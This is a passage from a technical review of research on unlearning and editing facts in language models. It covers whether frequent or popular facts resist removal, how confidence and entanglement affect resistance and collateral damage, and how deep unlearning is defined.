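The disagreement is partly about what has to be removed. If one document that mentions Paris as the capital of France were missing from the training text, the model would know the fact just as well, so that document's memorization score would be close to zero. Removing that document's influence is therefore easy, but removing the fact means undoing the combined effect of all the documents that contain it. Removing the influence of specific documents may be enough to satisfy a request to delete a person's record, but making a model ignorant of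 something requires removing the fact itself.

Difficulty can also mean the number of unlearning steps or the damage they do. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, used gradient ascent on a translation model with 220 million weights. Examples unlike the rest of the training data took more steps to unlearn, but removing them hardly affected translation quality. Unlearning ordinary examples lowered translation quality quickly and also made the model unlearn similar examples in the training data. If frequent facts behave like ordinary examples, the main problem with removing them may be the damage to everything else.

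### Other results from 2026

No direct replication of Krishnan and colleagues' experiments seems to have appeared by late 2026, and the newer evidence is mixed. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) compared nine types of question before and after unlearning. With NPO on Qwen3-8B, scores fell furthest on the types the model had answered best, from 51.0% to 1.7% for names and from 52.6% to 3.8% for genre. Questions about parents and family kept the highest score, 31.0%, followed by birth and origin at 28.5%. These scores are averages over types of question, and they don't show how often each fact appeared in the training data. The method also mattered, since GradDiff changed the scores of Llama-3.1-8B by less than 9 points for every type.

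Maharjan and Liu (2026) found in *ShadowBench* that unlearning leaves different traces for popular people than for little-known ones, so fame may also affect what kind of trace remains, not only how much.

*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) studied how models learn new facts by continuing to train existing models on documents with updated facts. How often an entity had appeared in the original training text was the best predictor of whether a model learned the update at all. The models learned new facts about frequent entities in the first few epochs and then began to lose them, but they hardly learned new facts about rare entities. Frequency helped the models learn, much as a high association value helps people.

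## Whether well-known facts are harder to edit

An edit has to remove an old answer and add a new one. Dense associations could make the new answer easier to add but the old one harder to remove. For example, a model might easily learn a new capital for France because it already has many associations with France, but still answer "Paris" when someone asks about the capital in an unusual way.

In 2024, Ma and colleagues ran an early test of whether well-known facts are harder to edit, using facts from CounterFact and a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. They measured each fact's popularity in three ways: monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, the number of links the subject has in the knowledge graph Wikidata, and the number of two-step paths in that graph between the subject and the answer. They call the last measure co-occurrence, although it doesn't count how often the two appear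 in the same text. They edited one fact per run with ROME or MEMIT and checked whether the new answer appeared in the model's output.

Success on the prompt used for the edit stayed high and fell only slightly as popularity rose, but success on paraphrases fell much more. The table shows roughly how far success for highly popular facts fell below the average, in percentage points.

| Measure of popularity | ROME | MEMIT |
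|---|---|---|
| Page views | 14 | 11 |
| Links in the graph | 21 | 13 |
| Two-step paths to the answer | 9 | 7 |

ROME averaged 74.7% on paraphrases, so a gap of 21 points would mean it worked for only a little over half of the best-connected facts. The paper gives no margins of error for these gaps. Subjects with many page views also tend to have many links, so the larger gap for links doesn't show that links matter independently of fame.

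On these paraphrases, the model gave the old answer in only about 2% of cases with either method, and in about a fifth of cases it gave neither answer. Much of the drop for popular facts may therefore have occurred because the new answers didn't generalize to other wordings, rather than because the old answers came back.

Old answers came back far more often in conversation. Ma and colleagues took 50 facts that they had successfully edited with MEMIT and had GPT-4 play a user who asked about related matters for up to five turns. In 38% of the conversations, the edited model returned to the original answer, and in another 22% it withdrew the new answer without settling on either. One edit had changed the author of the novel *Misery* to Richard Dawkins. When asked about Dawkins's profession, the model answered that he is a biologist, and it then contradicted itself about who wrote the book.

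This is clear evidence of suppression, since nobody had told the model the old answers. The researchers didn't sort the 50 facts by popularity, so the result doesn't show whether popularity matters. GPT-4 was also instructed to look for contradictions, so ordinary users would probably see fewer of them.

### Most tested facts are obscure

Editing benchmarks consist largely of facts about entities that few people look up. Ma and colleagues found that entities in CounterFact and zsRE often had between 100 and 1,000 page views a month, while two standard sets of general-knowledge questions had more entities with 10,000 to 100,000. If popular facts are harder to edit, published success rates overstate how well editing works on the facts people are likely to ask about.

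The editing methods also had little to replace for many of the benchmark facts. For about 15% of CounterFact's facts and about 40% of zsRE's, the unedited model gave the false answer at least as high a probability as the true one. Even with worked examples in the prompt, it produced the true answer for only 57% of the CounterFact facts. It did somewhat better on popular facts, with rank correlations mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. So part of the popularity effect could be the difference between replacing an existing answer and adding a missing one. Comparing popular and obscure facts on which the unedited model did equally well would separate that difference from the effect of popularity itself, but Ma and colleagues didn't do this.

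Newer editing methods do well on facts that the model already knows. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) tested edits only on CounterFact facts that the unedited model answered correctly. Its method resembles AlphaEdit but confines the edit to the few directions in the model's internal vectors that matter most for the fact. After 1,000 edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, the model gave the new answer to 90.3% of paraphrases with SUIT, 88.7% with AlphaEdit and 74.0% with MEMIT. This suggests that prior knowledge is not much of an obstacle to a good editor, at least on ordinary paraphrases. However, most CounterFact facts are obscure, and the paper does not report separate results for the popular ones.

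### Overriding a fact in the prompt

Gottesman and colleagues could measure co-occurrence directly because they had marked every entity in the training text of their LMEnt models. They tested in-context editing on the 1-billion-weight model. In a typical prompt, they stated that the capital of France is Rome, then gave the beginning of the same sentence for the model to complete. Each question had up to 50 false answers of the right type, all of which had appeared with the subject somewhere in the training text. They compared subject-answer pairs that had appeared together in 1 to 10 training steps with pairs that had appeared together in 100 or more.

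Edits succeeded most often when the subject and its original answer had rarely appeared together. How often those two had appeared together mattered more than how often the subject had appeared with the new answer. This effect took time to develop. At the first checkpoint, 58% to 78% of edits succeeded, depending on the type of pair. After about one pass through the training text, strongly associated answers became much harder to replace. For weakly associated answers, the success rate fell, partly recovered, and then fell again near the end of training.

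The success rate is probably high at the start of training because the model hasn't yet learned facts that conflict with the prompt, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and not because its memory is more flexible. Missing knowledge may also explain some of the difference between frequent and rare pairs later in training. The researchers included any question that at least one checkpoint had answered correctly, and these models learn frequent pairs better than rare ones, so the checkpoint being tested may not have learned the original answer for many of the rare pairs.

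This experiment left the weights unchanged, so it measures how far a model relies on its training when the prompt contradicts it. Ma and colleagues measured a different kind of resistance. The agreement between the two results is still useful because one experiment counted shared passages in the training text and the other used page views and graph links.

More surprisingly, Gottesman and colleagues found that a new answer was harder to install if it had often appeared with the subject. For example, a city that articles about France often mention would be harder to install in place of Paris than one they seldom mention. By contrast, people learn a new association more quickly for a meaningful word, and Antony's group found that people generally learned a second answer faster when it was closely related to the first. If models simply shared these advantages, an answer already linked to the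 subject should have been easier to install.

One possible reason is that a model trained on many texts mentioning France and Rome together has learned more firmly how they are actually related, and the false statement conflicts with that. This would resemble the interference that people showed with Catholic and Protestant names more than the learning of arbitrary word pairs. The comparison may also partly reflect how frequent the subject is, since only a subject that appears often can appear 100 times with a wrong answer. The experiment also did not test false answers that had never appeared with the subject.

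How common the new answer is in general may have the opposite effect. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) examined examples of edits before and after further training on other material. The edits that disappeared tended to involve rare terms, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. Some edits that had failed at first worked after the further training, and these involved common words such as "English". So a common word may last better as a new answer, even if a close link to the particular subject makes it harder to install. When an edit disappeared, the model didn't always return to the original answer. In one case, the edit changed "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after further training the model answered "London". The researchers found these patterns by reading examples, so they are suggestive at best.

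### Facts that fluctuated during training

Gottesman and colleagues also asked whether a fact's history during training predicts how easily it can be overridden. They counted how often the model's answer to each question switched between right and wrong across six checkpoints from the last two-thirds of training, and left out facts for which it never switched. They then ran the same in-context edits on the finished model.

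Edits succeeded more often when the answer had changed more times. The logistic regression coefficient was 0.54. If that is the effect of one additional change, each change multiplied the odds of success by about 1.7, which would raise a 50% chance of success to about 63%.

A likely explanation is that the model gives the right answer to such a question only slightly more probability than its rivals, so an ordinary training update or a sentence in the prompt can change its answer. Fluctuation would then be a sign of low confidence. The finished model may also have been wrong about some of these facts, in which case there was no correct answer to override. Because the researchers left out facts whose answers never changed, the result can't be extended directly to facts like the capital of France, which a model probably gets right at every checkpoint once it has learned it.

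### Broad concepts and specific facts

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether broad concepts are harder to edit than specific details. They started from one fact in each of four subjects, such as the discovery of the DNA double helix in 1953. GPT-4o arranged related knowledge in a hierarchy of root, intermediate and leaf levels, and wrote four-option questions for each level. Root questions ask what the double helix is or when scientists discovered it. Leaf questions ask about its effect on particular fields, such as forensic science.

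The researchers edited each level separately, with between 1 and 10,000 training examples. The table shows accuracy after editing with MEND, which uses a second network to compute the weight changes. Each figure is averaged over five training set sizes.

| Subject | Root | Intermediate | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 33.6% | 30.8% | 43.4% |
| Economics | 42.1% | 40.9% | 52.1% |
| Physics | 24.5% | 21.8% | 30.4% |
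| History | 10.3% | 10.0% | 14.0% |

Leaf edits did better than root edits in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The exception was physics with 1,000 examples, where root edits scored 28.7% and leaf edits 27.7%. The average gap was about 5 points with up to 1,000 examples and grew to about 17 points with 10,000, because root accuracy fell sharply while leaf accuracy held steady.

Luo and colleagues suggest that root edits are harder because a change to a broad concept has to fit with everything below it. If so, scores at the intermediate level should fall between those at the other two, but with MEND they were usually the lowest, below the root level in 17 of 20 comparisons. The low scores in history are also odd because they are below the 25% that guessing would give. The edited model must have been systematically choosing wrong options, possibly the old answers.

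The results for AlphaEdit, on 13 models, are much less consistent. With 1,000 examples, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters scored 58.3% at the root level and 25.0% at the leaf level in biology, but 41.7% and 62.5% in economics. The scores differ in steps of about 4.2 points, which implies that each is based on only 24 questions, so a few lucky answers could produce a large gap. Some of the scores probably don't measure editing. With 1,000 examples, the smallest Gemma model had exactly the same score at the root and leaf levels in each of the four subjects, and its accuracy on unrelated questions was about 23%, as one would expect from a broken model that gives the same letter every time.

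Even a clear difference between levels wouldn't show that densely associated facts are harder to edit. Luo and colleagues built all three levels around the same fact and did not count how often the concepts appear in training text or how many links they have. A leaf can be much more densely associated than the concept above it. In a hierarchy of places, for example, Paris would be a leaf under "capital city" but probably has more links than most broad concepts. The levels also use different kinds of question, some of which may be harder regardless of the edit.

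### Accepting a new answer and replacing the old one

Ma and colleagues' results suggest that popularity matters little when the test repeats the wording of the edit, and more when it doesn't. Other experiments show how large the gap between these two kinds of test can be. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and placed a sentence before the test prompt. An edit counted as successful only if the new answer appeared in the output and the old one did not. The table compares MEMIT with their method, CoRE, which prepares each edit with several preceding texts and reduces how much the model's internal state varies between them.

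| Sentence before the prompt | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Names the new answer | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Contains a word linked to the subject | 82.2% | 89.0% |
| Contains a word linked to the old answer | 72.7% | 83.1% |
| Names the old answer | 46.4% | 55.4% |

The bottom row exaggerates the problem, because models tend to repeat words they have just read. Before editing, the model gave the false new answer in 40.1% of cases when the preceding sentence named it, compared with 1.3% without a preceding sentence.

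The row above it is better evidence that the old answer is still in the weights. Suppose an edit has moved Tim Cook from Apple to Amazon, and someone mentions the iPhone before asking where he works. The prompt doesn't contain the word "Apple", so if the model says it, the link must come from training. A control experiment supports this. When the sentence came from the user, MEMIT's success was 73.9% with a word linked to the old answer and 85.2% with a random word.

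Words linked to the old answer lowered MEMIT's success more when they were rare than when they were common. The researchers measured rarity by counting how often each linked word appeared across the whole set of facts. "Magic Johnson", for example, was linked to almost nothing except Michael Jordan, while "English" was linked to thousands of entities. Rare words lowered MEMIT's success to 72.7%, but common ones lowered it only to 88.0%.

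When a fact has many links, a conversation has more ways to touch on something distinctive, which could be one reason edits to popular facts are less reliable. But many of a very popular answer's links may be too general to make a model recall it. Park, Choi and colleagues didn't compare facts with many links to facts with few, so their results can't settle this.

An edited model may also fail to judge its new answer true. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) joined each prompt to its new answer and asked the edited model to check the resulting statement. Accuracy on this task differed widely from success on the original prompt. Similarly, Krishnan and colleagues found that after unlearning, their model could no longer produce a fact but still judged it true. Luo and colleagues found that a model could still give the old fact when asked about the reverse of a relation, even after its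 answers to the direct question had changed. An edit that looks complete on one prompt may therefore have taught the model little more than to produce a particular word after a particular phrase.

### Popular facts in newer tests

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) tests editing on popular subjects, using the popular subset of RippleEdits, a benchmark for the consequences of an edit. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, a model asked what Prince's sibling does should give the new sibling's profession. It should also name the new sibling when asked about "Prince Roger Nelson", and its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same.

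Park, Kim and Jo also tested SUIT on RippleEdits, where it did about as well as earlier methods or better. But comparing methods on the same facts can't show whether popular subjects are harder to edit than obscure ones.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested how five editing methods affect related facts in GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did so, but 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. The damage was greater when the facts that should have stayed the same lay close together in the model's internal space. This is a correlation across existing facts, and the researchers don't treat it as causal.

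Fame seems to make a fact more exposed to this kind of damage. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) grouped facts by how many links in a knowledge graph point to the answer. After an edit to a nearby fact, the popular ones changed from right to wrong more often than the obscure ones in all four models tested. This was true whether the edited fact itself was popular or obscure. The researchers had expected the reverse, since models make more mistakes about obscure facts to begin with. (As with forgetting during training, a fair comparison has to start from the facts that the model had right.)

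This is compatible with the finding that popular facts are harder to edit reliably. A fact is accidentally damaged if any other answer becomes more probable than the right one on the tested question, but a successful edit must make one particular new answer the most probable and keep it so when the wording or the conversation changes.

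## Why strong or entangled knowledge resists removal

A well-known fact could be hard to change for two reasons. The model may give the old answer a very high probability, so an update has to lower that probability further (strength). Or the fact may share internal structure with knowledge that should stay, so changing the fact also disturbs that knowledge (entanglement). Famous facts may well have both properties, and experiments that sort facts by frequency or page views can't separate their effects.

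Resistance is how much intervention it takes to remove the old answer, and collateral damage is how much other knowledge the model has lost by then. Either could be high while the other is low. For example, a fact that takes a lot of intervention to remove could still disappear without affecting other knowledge.

### How confidence slows gradient ascent

This calculation illustrates why confidence can matter so much, though it is not a published result about language models. Suppose a model can answer only "Paris" or "Lyon", and gives "Paris" a probability of $p$. The log-odds, $m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, are zero when the two answers are equally probable and grow as $p$ increases. Suppose also that training adjusts $m$ directly.

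Gradient ascent lowers $\log p$. Since $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$, the slope of $\log p$ with respect to $m$ is $1-p$, or $1/(1+e^m)$. Let $t$ be the amount of training, meaning the learning rate added up over all the steps. For small steps,

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=-\frac{1}{1+e^m}$$

The training needed to bring $m$ down to zero, where the odds are even, is therefore

$$t=\int_0^m(1+e^u)\,du=m+e^m-1$$

Training the model to answer "Lyon" instead lowers $-\log(1-p)$, whose slope is $p$. Now $m$ falls at the rate $1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the training needed is

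$$t=\int_0^m(1+e^{-u})\,du=m+1-e^{-m}$$

| Starting probability of "Paris" | Log-odds | Gradient ascent to even odds | Training towards "Lyon" to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 103 | 5.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 1,005 | 7.9 |

Raising a model's confidence in the right answer from 90% to 99.9% makes gradient ascent about 100 times slower, but training towards a new answer takes only about two and a half times as long. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of the ordinary training update without changing its size, and that update is tiny when the model is nearly certain of the right answer.

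Gradient ascent speeds up once the odds are even. Lowering "Paris" from 50% to 1% takes only 5.6 more units, and $m$ then keeps falling at a nearly constant rate, as in the collapse that Zhang and colleagues described.

Comparing facts at a single setting can exaggerate the difference between them when each fact declines slowly at first and then collapses. A fact that started at 90% would be gone well before 100 units of training, while one that started at 99.9% would still be at about 99.89% at that point.

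### Whether real unlearning starts slowly

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) tracked gradient ascent on TOFU for about 60 steps and measured how strongly each update would raise the model's loss on the material to forget. The effect was close to zero at first and strongest between steps 20 and 40. The harm to other material followed much the same curve, so the steps that removed the facts also did the most damage elsewhere.

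*Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) tested this more directly on a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Before unlearning, the model assigned a probability above 0.99 to 77.2% of the tokens it was meant to forget. The paper compared two losses that pull the predictions towards an anchor distribution. The losses differ only in the order of the two distributions in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an asymmetric measure of mismatch. After two epochs, 55.8% of the tokens were still above 0.99 with one loss, but only 2.4% were with the other.

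The two-answer model accounts for this difference. If the language model gives "Paris" a probability of $p$ and the anchor gives it a probability of $a$, the loss that worked has a slope of $p-a$, which is large when the language model is confident. The slope of the other loss contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero in that case.

Yang (2025), in *CE-U*, made the same point about gradient ascent and proposed a loss whose push on the old answer is proportional to $p$. With only two possible answers, this is the same as training towards "Lyon". When Yang used it to remove 5% of the TOFU authors from a Llama 2 model, the model's general usefulness stayed at 0.61. But a statistical test still distinguished it from a model that had never seen those authors, with a p-value of about 0.002, far below those Fan and colleagues reported for NPO or SimNPO. A fast start evidently doesn't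 guarantee complete removal. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* likewise found that training on substitute answers removed the targeted knowledge only in the early steps, and might later even help the model relearn it.

Several popular losses change the weight on each token, but mostly late in unlearning, as the model loses confidence. Weighted gradient ascent multiplies a token's loss by $p^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. This factor is close to its maximum of 1 when the model is confident, and NPO's weight also starts at 1, so neither method speeds up the start of unlearning, though both slow the later collapse. *CALIBURN* (2026) gives larger weights to tokens that the model still predicts confidently, but its weight can't exceed a fixed constant, so it can't fully offset a gradient that shrinks with $1-p$. Such weights can still shift the balance within a batch, because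 facts that are already gone take up less of each update.

The choice of optimiser probably matters more. The calculation assumes plain gradient steps, but many unlearning experiments use Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If the model is unlearning a single fact, this scales a tiny gradient up to an ordinary step. The log-odds would then fall at a roughly constant rate, and a fact at 99.9% would take about three times as long as one at 90%, rather than 100 times. With many facts in a batch the benefit is smaller, because the less confident facts produce larger gradients, which dominate the running average.

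One experiment, in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), did use plain gradient ascent. It tested whether resistance to unlearning could reveal which sentences had been in the training text of OLMo-2, a model with 1 billion weights, on the theory that memorized sentences would resist more. After adjusting for the model's starting loss on each sentence, resistance distinguished seen from unseen sentences at 0.54 on one set and 0.40 on another, where 0.5 is chance. This suggests that exposure adds little resistance beyond its effect on the model's confidence. But the experiment stopped after 44 to 46 steps and tested only the sentences being unlearned. Strength of this kind can't easily explain why Krishnan and colleagues' high-count facts survived in biographies after the model had stopped giving them in answer to questions.

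### Where unlearning stops

Even after unlearning has made an answer improbable, the model may still favour it more than a model that never learned it would. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 14 unlearning methods on TOFU, using Llama 3 models of three sizes. At the point in each answer where the model was least certain, the study compared the log-probability of the right token with that of the most probable alternative. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and size, this margin stayed above that of a model trained without the forget set. The one exception was GradDiff on the largest model, where it also destroyed the model's general usefulness.

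Yin and colleagues first consider losses such as NPO, whose push to lower the answer's probability weakens as the answer becomes improbable. The retain loss's push doesn't weaken, so the two eventually balance. If training has reached that balance, more epochs with the same loss won't lower the answer's probability further. For methods whose push doesn't weaken, including GradDiff and RMU, they don't derive a limit but assume that the retain loss keeps the old answer's probability above a certain level.

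In their theory, that level can rise with the overlap between the forget and retain sets. On TOFU, about 44% of the adjacent word pairs in the forget set also occur in the retain set. If the theory is right, part of the resistance comes from entanglement, because the retain loss protects features that both sets use. They didn't compare strongly and weakly learned facts, so the result doesn't show that confident answers stop at a higher level.

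### How an edit disturbs other inputs

Editing allows a more exact account of entanglement, because ROME's change to the model has a simple formula. Let $k$ be the key for the subject and $d=v_*-Wk$ the wanted change in its value. For any other input with key $x$, the edit changes the output of the matrix by

$$d\;\frac{k^\top C^{-1}x}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive this fraction and show that an edit leaves another fact's value untouched only if the fraction is zero. To get the average effect over many inputs, take the squared length of the change and average it over $x$. The only part that varies is $(k^\top C^{-1}x)^2$. If $C$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over those inputs, then

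$$\mathbb{E}\big[(k^\top C^{-1}x)^2\big]=k^\top C^{-1}CC^{-1}k=k^\top C^{-1}k$$

and the mean squared disturbance is

$$\frac{|d|^2}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

(ROME defines $C$ as a sum and not an average, but the scale cancels out of its update.)

Suppose that two keys have length 1, and that keys from ordinary text have a mean squared component of 4 along the direction of the first and 0.25 along the direction of the second. Then $k^\top C^{-1}k$ is 0.25 for the first key and 4 for the second, so the same change in value causes 16 times as much mean squared disturbance for the first. No other exact edit to the same matrix would cause less disturbance, because ROME's formula already gives the minimum.

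This is purely collateral damage, because ROME produces the wanted value exactly in both cases and so neither fact resists the edit. MEMIT behaves differently because it balances storing the new fact against preserving old ones. For one fact in one layer, with $C_0 = C$ and $s=k^\top C^{-1}k$, MEMIT makes only a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the wanted change $d$, and its mean squared disturbance is $|d|^2s/(1+s)^2$.

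| Variance along the key | ROME: share of wanted change | ROME: disturbance | MEMIT: share of wanted change | MEMIT: disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | $4\,\lvert d\rvert^2$ | 20% | $0.16\,\lvert d\rvert^2$ |
| 0.25 | 100% | $0.25\,\lvert d\rvert^2$ | 80% | $0.16\,\lvert d\rvert^2$ |

The same difference between two keys thus appears as damage with ROME and as resistance with MEMIT. The exact figures depend on the choice of scale, and in practice MEMIT scales $C$ and spreads its edits over several layers. But any method that limits damage, including unlearning with a retain loss, can turn entanglement into resistance. An experiment that reports only success, or only damage, may therefore miss the effect of entanglement.

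A stronger association could also increase the disturbance, which grows with the square of $d$. If the rest of the network strongly favours "Paris", the edit may need a larger $d$ to make the model answer "Lyon".

### Whether famous entities have entangled keys

This applies to famous entities only if their keys lie in high-variance directions. No published study seems to have measured directly whether they do, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

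Part of the assumption is true almost by definition. If mentions of France supply a share $q$ of the sampled keys, and all have roughly the same key, the edit changes the output by about $d$ at each of those mentions. The mean squared disturbance is then at least about $q|d|^2$, so its minimum is higher for a frequent subject. But this part of the disturbance affects other facts about France, and it doesn't show whether the edit affects facts about Spain. The size of this part also depends on the sample. *Moir* (2026) points out that $C$ describes whatever texts supplied the keys, so a subject that is common in Wikipedia may be rare in computer code.

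Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Popularity*, tested whether editing a fact about a more connected entity does more damage to a model's knowledge. They trained small models on invented knowledge graphs with 200 entities. In some graphs, a few entities had far more links than the rest, as in real data. In others, the links were spread fairly evenly. The researchers used ROME to replace one fact about an entity with a special "deleted" answer, then measured accuracy on all the facts. In the uneven graphs, the correlation between an entity's number of links and the loss of accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.99, depending on the model's size. In the even graphs, it was 0.21 to 0.30, perhaps because the entities differed so little in their number of links.

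The paper calls the side effects catastrophic, but the worst deletion lowered accuracy by only 1.13 percentage points, and the average was below 0.1. A simpler explanation than high-variance keys is that ROME's key represents the subject, so changing one fact about a subject can damage other facts about it, and a well-connected subject has more facts to damage. Measuring accuracy separately for facts about other subjects would show whether the damage spreads to them.

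Keys for different subjects seem to be well separated. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found an average cosine similarity of about 0.04 between the keys of different subjects in Qwen2.5-7B, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical directions. For different wordings of the same fact, it was 0.88 to 0.92. They conclude that $C$ is unnecessary for protecting other subjects. But a few pairs can still be close together when the average is near zero. Hu and colleagues calculated their interference fraction for many pairs of facts and found that most values were near zero, but the distribution had heavy tails. Larger models had less interference, so results from small models may overstate the problem.

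Frequency affects how models represent words and facts. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked a few unusually large dimensions of the hidden states in the older models BERT and RoBERTa to how often tokens appeared in training. Merullo (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that a simple linear map is better at getting from a subject to its answer when the two co-occur often. Both findings make the assumption more plausible, but neither concerns the variance of the keys that ROME edits.

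Other results suggest that heavily repeated material can be easy to separate from a model's general abilities. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) removed the directions in a model's weights that matter little on average across the training data. This mainly suppressed recitation of memorized text and left general abilities largely intact, so a much-repeated slogan might be strong without being very entangled. Park and colleagues, who developed SUIT, found that part of each key is similar across many entities, and that an edit that includes this part can affect unrelated entities. If the shared part causes most of the damage, an entity's fame may matter less than how much of its key is shared.

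A single edit can also severely damage a model because of an inconsistency in the editing method's implementation. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) examined cases where one ROME edit caused a model to collapse, and traced the damage to an abnormally small denominator in the update. The implementation used keys computed with preceding text in one place and without it in another, and the two kinds of key differ greatly when the subject is the first token. Using the same kind of key throughout prevented the collapse.

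### Models with more and less entangled knowledge

To test whether entanglement causes damage, Wybitul and colleagues made six models that differed in how entangled their knowledge was. Each had 254 million weights and was trained on the same Wikipedia text. In every layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. For the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps, biology articles could change only the reserved weights. In those same steps, they switched the reserved parts off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the model learned to do without them. Biology generally became more separate from other knowledge as the share of these steps increased.

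Each model then unlearned biology with three methods. The damage, measured as the increase in loss on unrelated articles, was compared at the point where the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4.

| Unlearning method | How much lower the damage was in the most separated models than in the ordinary one | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | Clear gap between models with up to 40% and at least 60% special training |
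| RMU | About 4 times | The model with 20% special training did as well as the most separated ones |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times | Error ranges overlap |

Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set while pushing all the weights away from their original values. It doesn't target biology directly, which may be why separation helped it least. RMU initially caused about a hundredth as much damage as this method, so its fourfold reduction matters less in practice.

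With weighted gradient ascent, damage to closely related subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, followed a similar pattern and was about four times as high in the ordinary model as in the most separated ones. With RMU, the damage showed no clear order across models. These subjects are a harder test because none of the methods trained on them to protect them.

The experiment is the best evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage, since the text and the unlearning methods were the same for every model. But the training procedure differed, and Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that it may have changed other properties too. For example, it concentrates biology in a few units, so the benefit might come partly from having the knowledge in one place. The researchers also compared the models at equal amounts of forgetting, which measures the collateral damage but doesn't show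 whether the ordinary model resisted forgetting more. Biology is also a whole field, so the result may not apply to a single fact such as the capital of France.

### Predicting the damage beforehand

If damage depends on what the forget set shares with other material, it should be predictable before unlearning. Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to predict it in *PreUnlearn*, using two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. After unlearning each set, they measured how much worse the model predicted the forgotten passages, other passages on the same topic, and passages on different topics.

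Gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 did less damage on text less related to the forgotten passages, but it still affected other topics. Perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) rose to 5.2 times its original value on the forgotten passages, 3.8 times on the same topic and 2.4 times on other topics. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively. NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model towards an adjusted version of its own predictions, did far less damage, but they raised perplexity on the forgotten passages by at most 65%.

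Su and colleagues divided the damage to each evaluation set by the amount of forgetting achieved, both on a logarithmic scale. They fitted statistical models to predict this ratio from 80 features of the evaluation text and the text to be forgotten. On Llama 3.1, the best models explained 82% to 85% of the variation on topics left out of the fitting. On a final topic set aside entirely, they explained 71% for gradient ascent, 58% for NPO and 87% for UNDIAL. The strongest predictor was the distance between the two texts' average positions in a semantic space, with greater distance predicting less damage. Distance alone ranked the risks about as well as the full set of features for UNDIAL, but less well for gradient ascent and NPO.

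These positions come from a separate, much smaller language model, so they measure how similar the texts are, not how the unlearned model stores them. Similar texts probably share more structure inside a model, but the study doesn't show that this sharing causes the damage. It also doesn't measure how often each passage's facts appeared in training. Still, someone choosing between several forget sets could use such positions to identify the riskier ones without unlearning them all first.

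### When resistance and damage occur together

*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* uses model circuits to score the difficulty of TOFU questions, and it offers a rare comparison of resistance to unlearning with damage to other knowledge. The hard forget set lowered unlearning effectiveness by about 14 points, and it lowered performance on retained facts and on general knowledge by 2.4 points each. The questions that resisted more also caused slightly more damage, as one would expect if they were more entangled with other knowledge. But the difference in resistance was much larger than the difference in damage, so entanglement may not be the whole explanation. The researchers chose the hard questions partly because their loss stayed low after unlearning, and high starting confidence could produce that too.

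Wybitul and colleagues' method could help test whether strength or entanglement explains the resistance. Researchers could insert invented biology facts into the training text different numbers of times, then train one model that keeps biology separate and one that doesn't. If strength causes resistance, the most repeated facts should take longest to remove in both models. If entanglement matters more, separation should reduce both the damage from removal and the extra time that a retain loss adds.

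## Why removing one fact can leave it recoverable from others

An old answer can also survive because other facts imply it. Suppose an update completely removes the fact that Paris is the capital of France from a model, but leaves the facts that the Louvre is in Paris and that the Louvre is in the French capital. Anyone who gets both statements from the model can infer the missing fact, and the model may be able to infer it too. This can happen even if the old answer wasn't especially strong or entangled, as long as the model retains enough related facts.

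Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, proposed a stricter standard for removal, which they call deep unlearning. (Two of them later ran the experiments on paraphrased facts.) Let $K$ be the set of facts that a model knows, $R$ a set of rules for deducing facts from one another, and $U$ the facts that an unlearning method removes. Then $\Omega(K\setminus U,R)$ is everything that follows from the remaining facts, including those facts themselves. The method deeply unlearns a target fact $k$ only if

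$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,\,R)$$

Unlearning a fact $k$ is superficial if $k$ still follows from the facts that remain. Whether it follows depends on the inference rules, so adding a rule can turn a deep removal into a superficial one.

### A family example

Suppose a model knows four facts:

- Anna's child is Ben.
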